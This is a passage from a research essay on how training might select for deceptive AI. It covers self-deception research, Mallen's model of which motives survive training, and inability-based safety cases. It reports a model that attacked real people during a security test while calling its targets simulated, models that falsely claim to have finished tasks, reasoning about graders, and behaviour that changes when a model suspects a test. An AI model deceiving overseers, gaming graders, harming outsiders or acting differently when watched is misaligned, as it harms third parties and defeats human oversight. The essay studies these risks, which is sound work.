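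Critics doubt that the danger of exposure was ever great enough to favour self-deception. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. William von Hippel and Trivers replied in 2011 that most such studies use trivial lies told by strangers, and that the judges cannot question them. Critics also argue that overconfidence may be an ordinary bias, in which no part of the mind knows the truth. This matters less here, because a sincere exaggeration that spreads by persuading people is functional deception either way. A more serious problem is that the experiments can't show that natural selection built the tendency, since people may learn from experience that confidence persuades.

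AI training could create a similar pressure. If developers penalise a model for writing that it plans to deceive someone, it can avoid the penalty by writing that the error message is harmless. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning that looks somewhat like this. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. The investigators then ran simulated versions of the test. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

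So the model could recognise the harm, yet its reasoning during the task often reached a different conclusion, as a self-deceiver's would. But language models can give inconsistent answers to differently worded questions without hiding anything from themselves. This pattern would also be a product of selection only if training had rewarded such justifications, and the investigation does not establish that it did.

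### Which motives can training leave in place?

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a way to approach this question in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Mallen defines cognitive patterns as any computations inside an AI that affect what it does. A pattern has more influence the more differently the AI would act without it, and training increases that influence when the behaviour the pattern causes earns reward. To predict whether a pattern will last, one asks what it would make the AI do in training and whether those actions would preserve its influence when people use the AI.

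Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If the easiest way to raise the number is to write better programs, the reward used in training rises too, and training strengthens the goal. But if the model can simply edit the log, that reward stays the same and the goal is not strengthened. So training can strengthen a goal other than reward, as long as pursuing it also brings reward.

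In Mallen's model, several kinds of motive can fit training equally well. Systems he calls fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence. Schemers want influence so they can achieve something else later. The same behaviour can also come from a patchwork of narrower motives and habits that together maximise reward.

Mallen mentions sincere false beliefs only in a footnote. A model may lose reward because it refuses to cheat on a faulty test of its program. Training might then make it want to cheat, or make it believe that the developers want it to cheat. In the second case, the model should stop once the developers convince it that they don't.

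The formula for training with a penalty for drift from the original model shows why reward alone cannot determine which of these causes lies behind the false reports. Suppose that, before training, a model's rare false reports come from habit, false belief, a wish for reward and a long-term plan in the ratio 70:20:9:1. If all of them earn the same reward, training multiplies their frequencies by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same even though false reports may go from rare to almost universal.

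A small difference in reward can change this. If a wish for reward led the model to slightly better answers, worth an extra 0.1 on average, a penalty of 0.05 would multiply the wish's frequency relative to the other causes by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, making it almost as common a cause as habit. This calculation treats the causes as separate variants, but in a real network they may overlap and reinforce one another.

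When rewards are equal, the outcome depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning every influence other than selection on behaviour. Some favour general motives. A wish for reward can guide a model through a task for which it has no habit, so training on varied tasks may keep strengthening that wish. Others favour habits, which take less computation than working out what will earn reward. The model's earlier training on human writing also matters, because it determines which behaviour the model initially tries.

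The priors for scheming are particularly uncertain. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to earn reward now, which might make scheming more likely than a wish for reward alone. One commenter replied that counting possible goals proves nothing without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect the opposite. A schemer needs extra reasoning to stop pursuing reward when its real goal requires it. If its goal never requires this in training, the unused reasoning may disappear and leave only the wish for reward. Nobody knows how strong these influences are, so Mallen's model is more useful for showing which motives could survive training than for predicting which will.

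Developers also test models and reject or retrain those that misbehave, which adds another round of selection. An honest test may expose a model that seeks reward, but a schemer would try to pass so that developers release it. This selection could therefore leave models with motives that testers can't detect.

### Can training strengthen reasoning about graders?

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its model o3 began to reason more about graders and oversight during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. That training did not include tests of whether the model would act as its developers intended, yet the share of answers in which it recognised such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning did not explain the general increase, because thoughts about oversight also became more common in a scenario where the model wrote roughly as much as before.

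One of the scenarios gave the model an impossible programming task to see whether it would falsely claim to have finished. The model reasoned about graders or oversight in 62.1% of attempts at the end of this stage of training, and in 58.3% after later training to prepare it for release. Selection may therefore strengthen the kind of reasoning that would make a false report intentional. But a model can also think about a grader to understand an unclear task. When the model did misbehave, OpenAI could not tell why from its written reasoning.

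Such reasoning appears to be much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

A model's own reasoning may also change its motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Mallen's account leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. A model that noticed its habit of reporting success might decide to stop. It might also conclude that the habit serves some purpose and continue deliberately, in which case deception that began without intent would become intentional. Mallen later accepted that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motives. He added that motives could develop further while a model is in use, as ideas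 do in human cultures, if copies of the model share memories and learn from one another.

### When a model cannot scheme

A developer may try to show that a model is safe by arguing that it lacks the abilities scheming requires. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, examine what such an argument would need. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, whether during training or later, and break down the risk as follows:

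P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

If these probabilities were 5%, 20% and 10%, the risk would be their product, 0.1%. An argument from inability is meant to bring the first probability close to zero, perhaps by showing that the model can't understand its own situation or reason about it well enough to scheme. If the model certainly couldn't scheme, the risk would be zero.

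That would be a good argument against scheming, the only use Balesni and colleagues propose for it. It would not rule out selected deception, because the formula does not cover false reports that come from habit or mistaken belief. Like Ofria's organisms, a model can produce these without understanding its situation.

The argument may not rule out intentional deception either. To lie for a high rating, a model has to predict what a grader will believe, but it doesn't need a goal beyond the current task. A model could do this without being able to carry out the complex, multi-step plans that scheming requires.

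Unplanned selected deception may well be narrower than scheming. A habit of reporting success should appear mainly in situations like those where it was rewarded. The habit does not by itself lead the model to disable a monitor, copy itself to another computer or behave well until a better opportunity comes. It is also less likely to adapt to a new kind of check, so better inspection will probably expose it.

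Narrow deception can still do serious damage. Balesni and colleagues worry that a scheming model could misrepresent the results of safety research. A model that had only learned to present weak results as strong could also mislead researchers, though a schemer could choose the errors that would do the most harm. Training on more varied tasks may also extend a misleading habit to more situations or replace it with a more general motive.

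As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are unable to scheme. Balesni and colleagues already thought in 2024 that leading models were close to reasoning well enough to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

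### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes it harder to rule out reasoning about graders as the cause of a misleading answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

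A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic therefore used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

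Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of being in a test, and decreases when they add it. A low rate of deception in a test may therefore partly reflect the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

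Researchers cannot solve this problem by keeping only runs where a model writes nothing about a test, because models can increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same tests could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A thought such as "the grader will not check this" presumably takes much less reasoning.

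Researchers could instead compare accurate and flawed rewards, as Wen and colleagues did, but in a model too simple to reason about graders. If only the flawed reward made misleading answers more common, selection would be the likely cause, but the result would not show what produces the same answers in a more capable model. For the more capable model, researchers could suppress its internal signs of test awareness and see whether its false reports continue. If they did, suspicion of a test would be an unlikely explanation, but the model might still be reasoning about what the user will believe.
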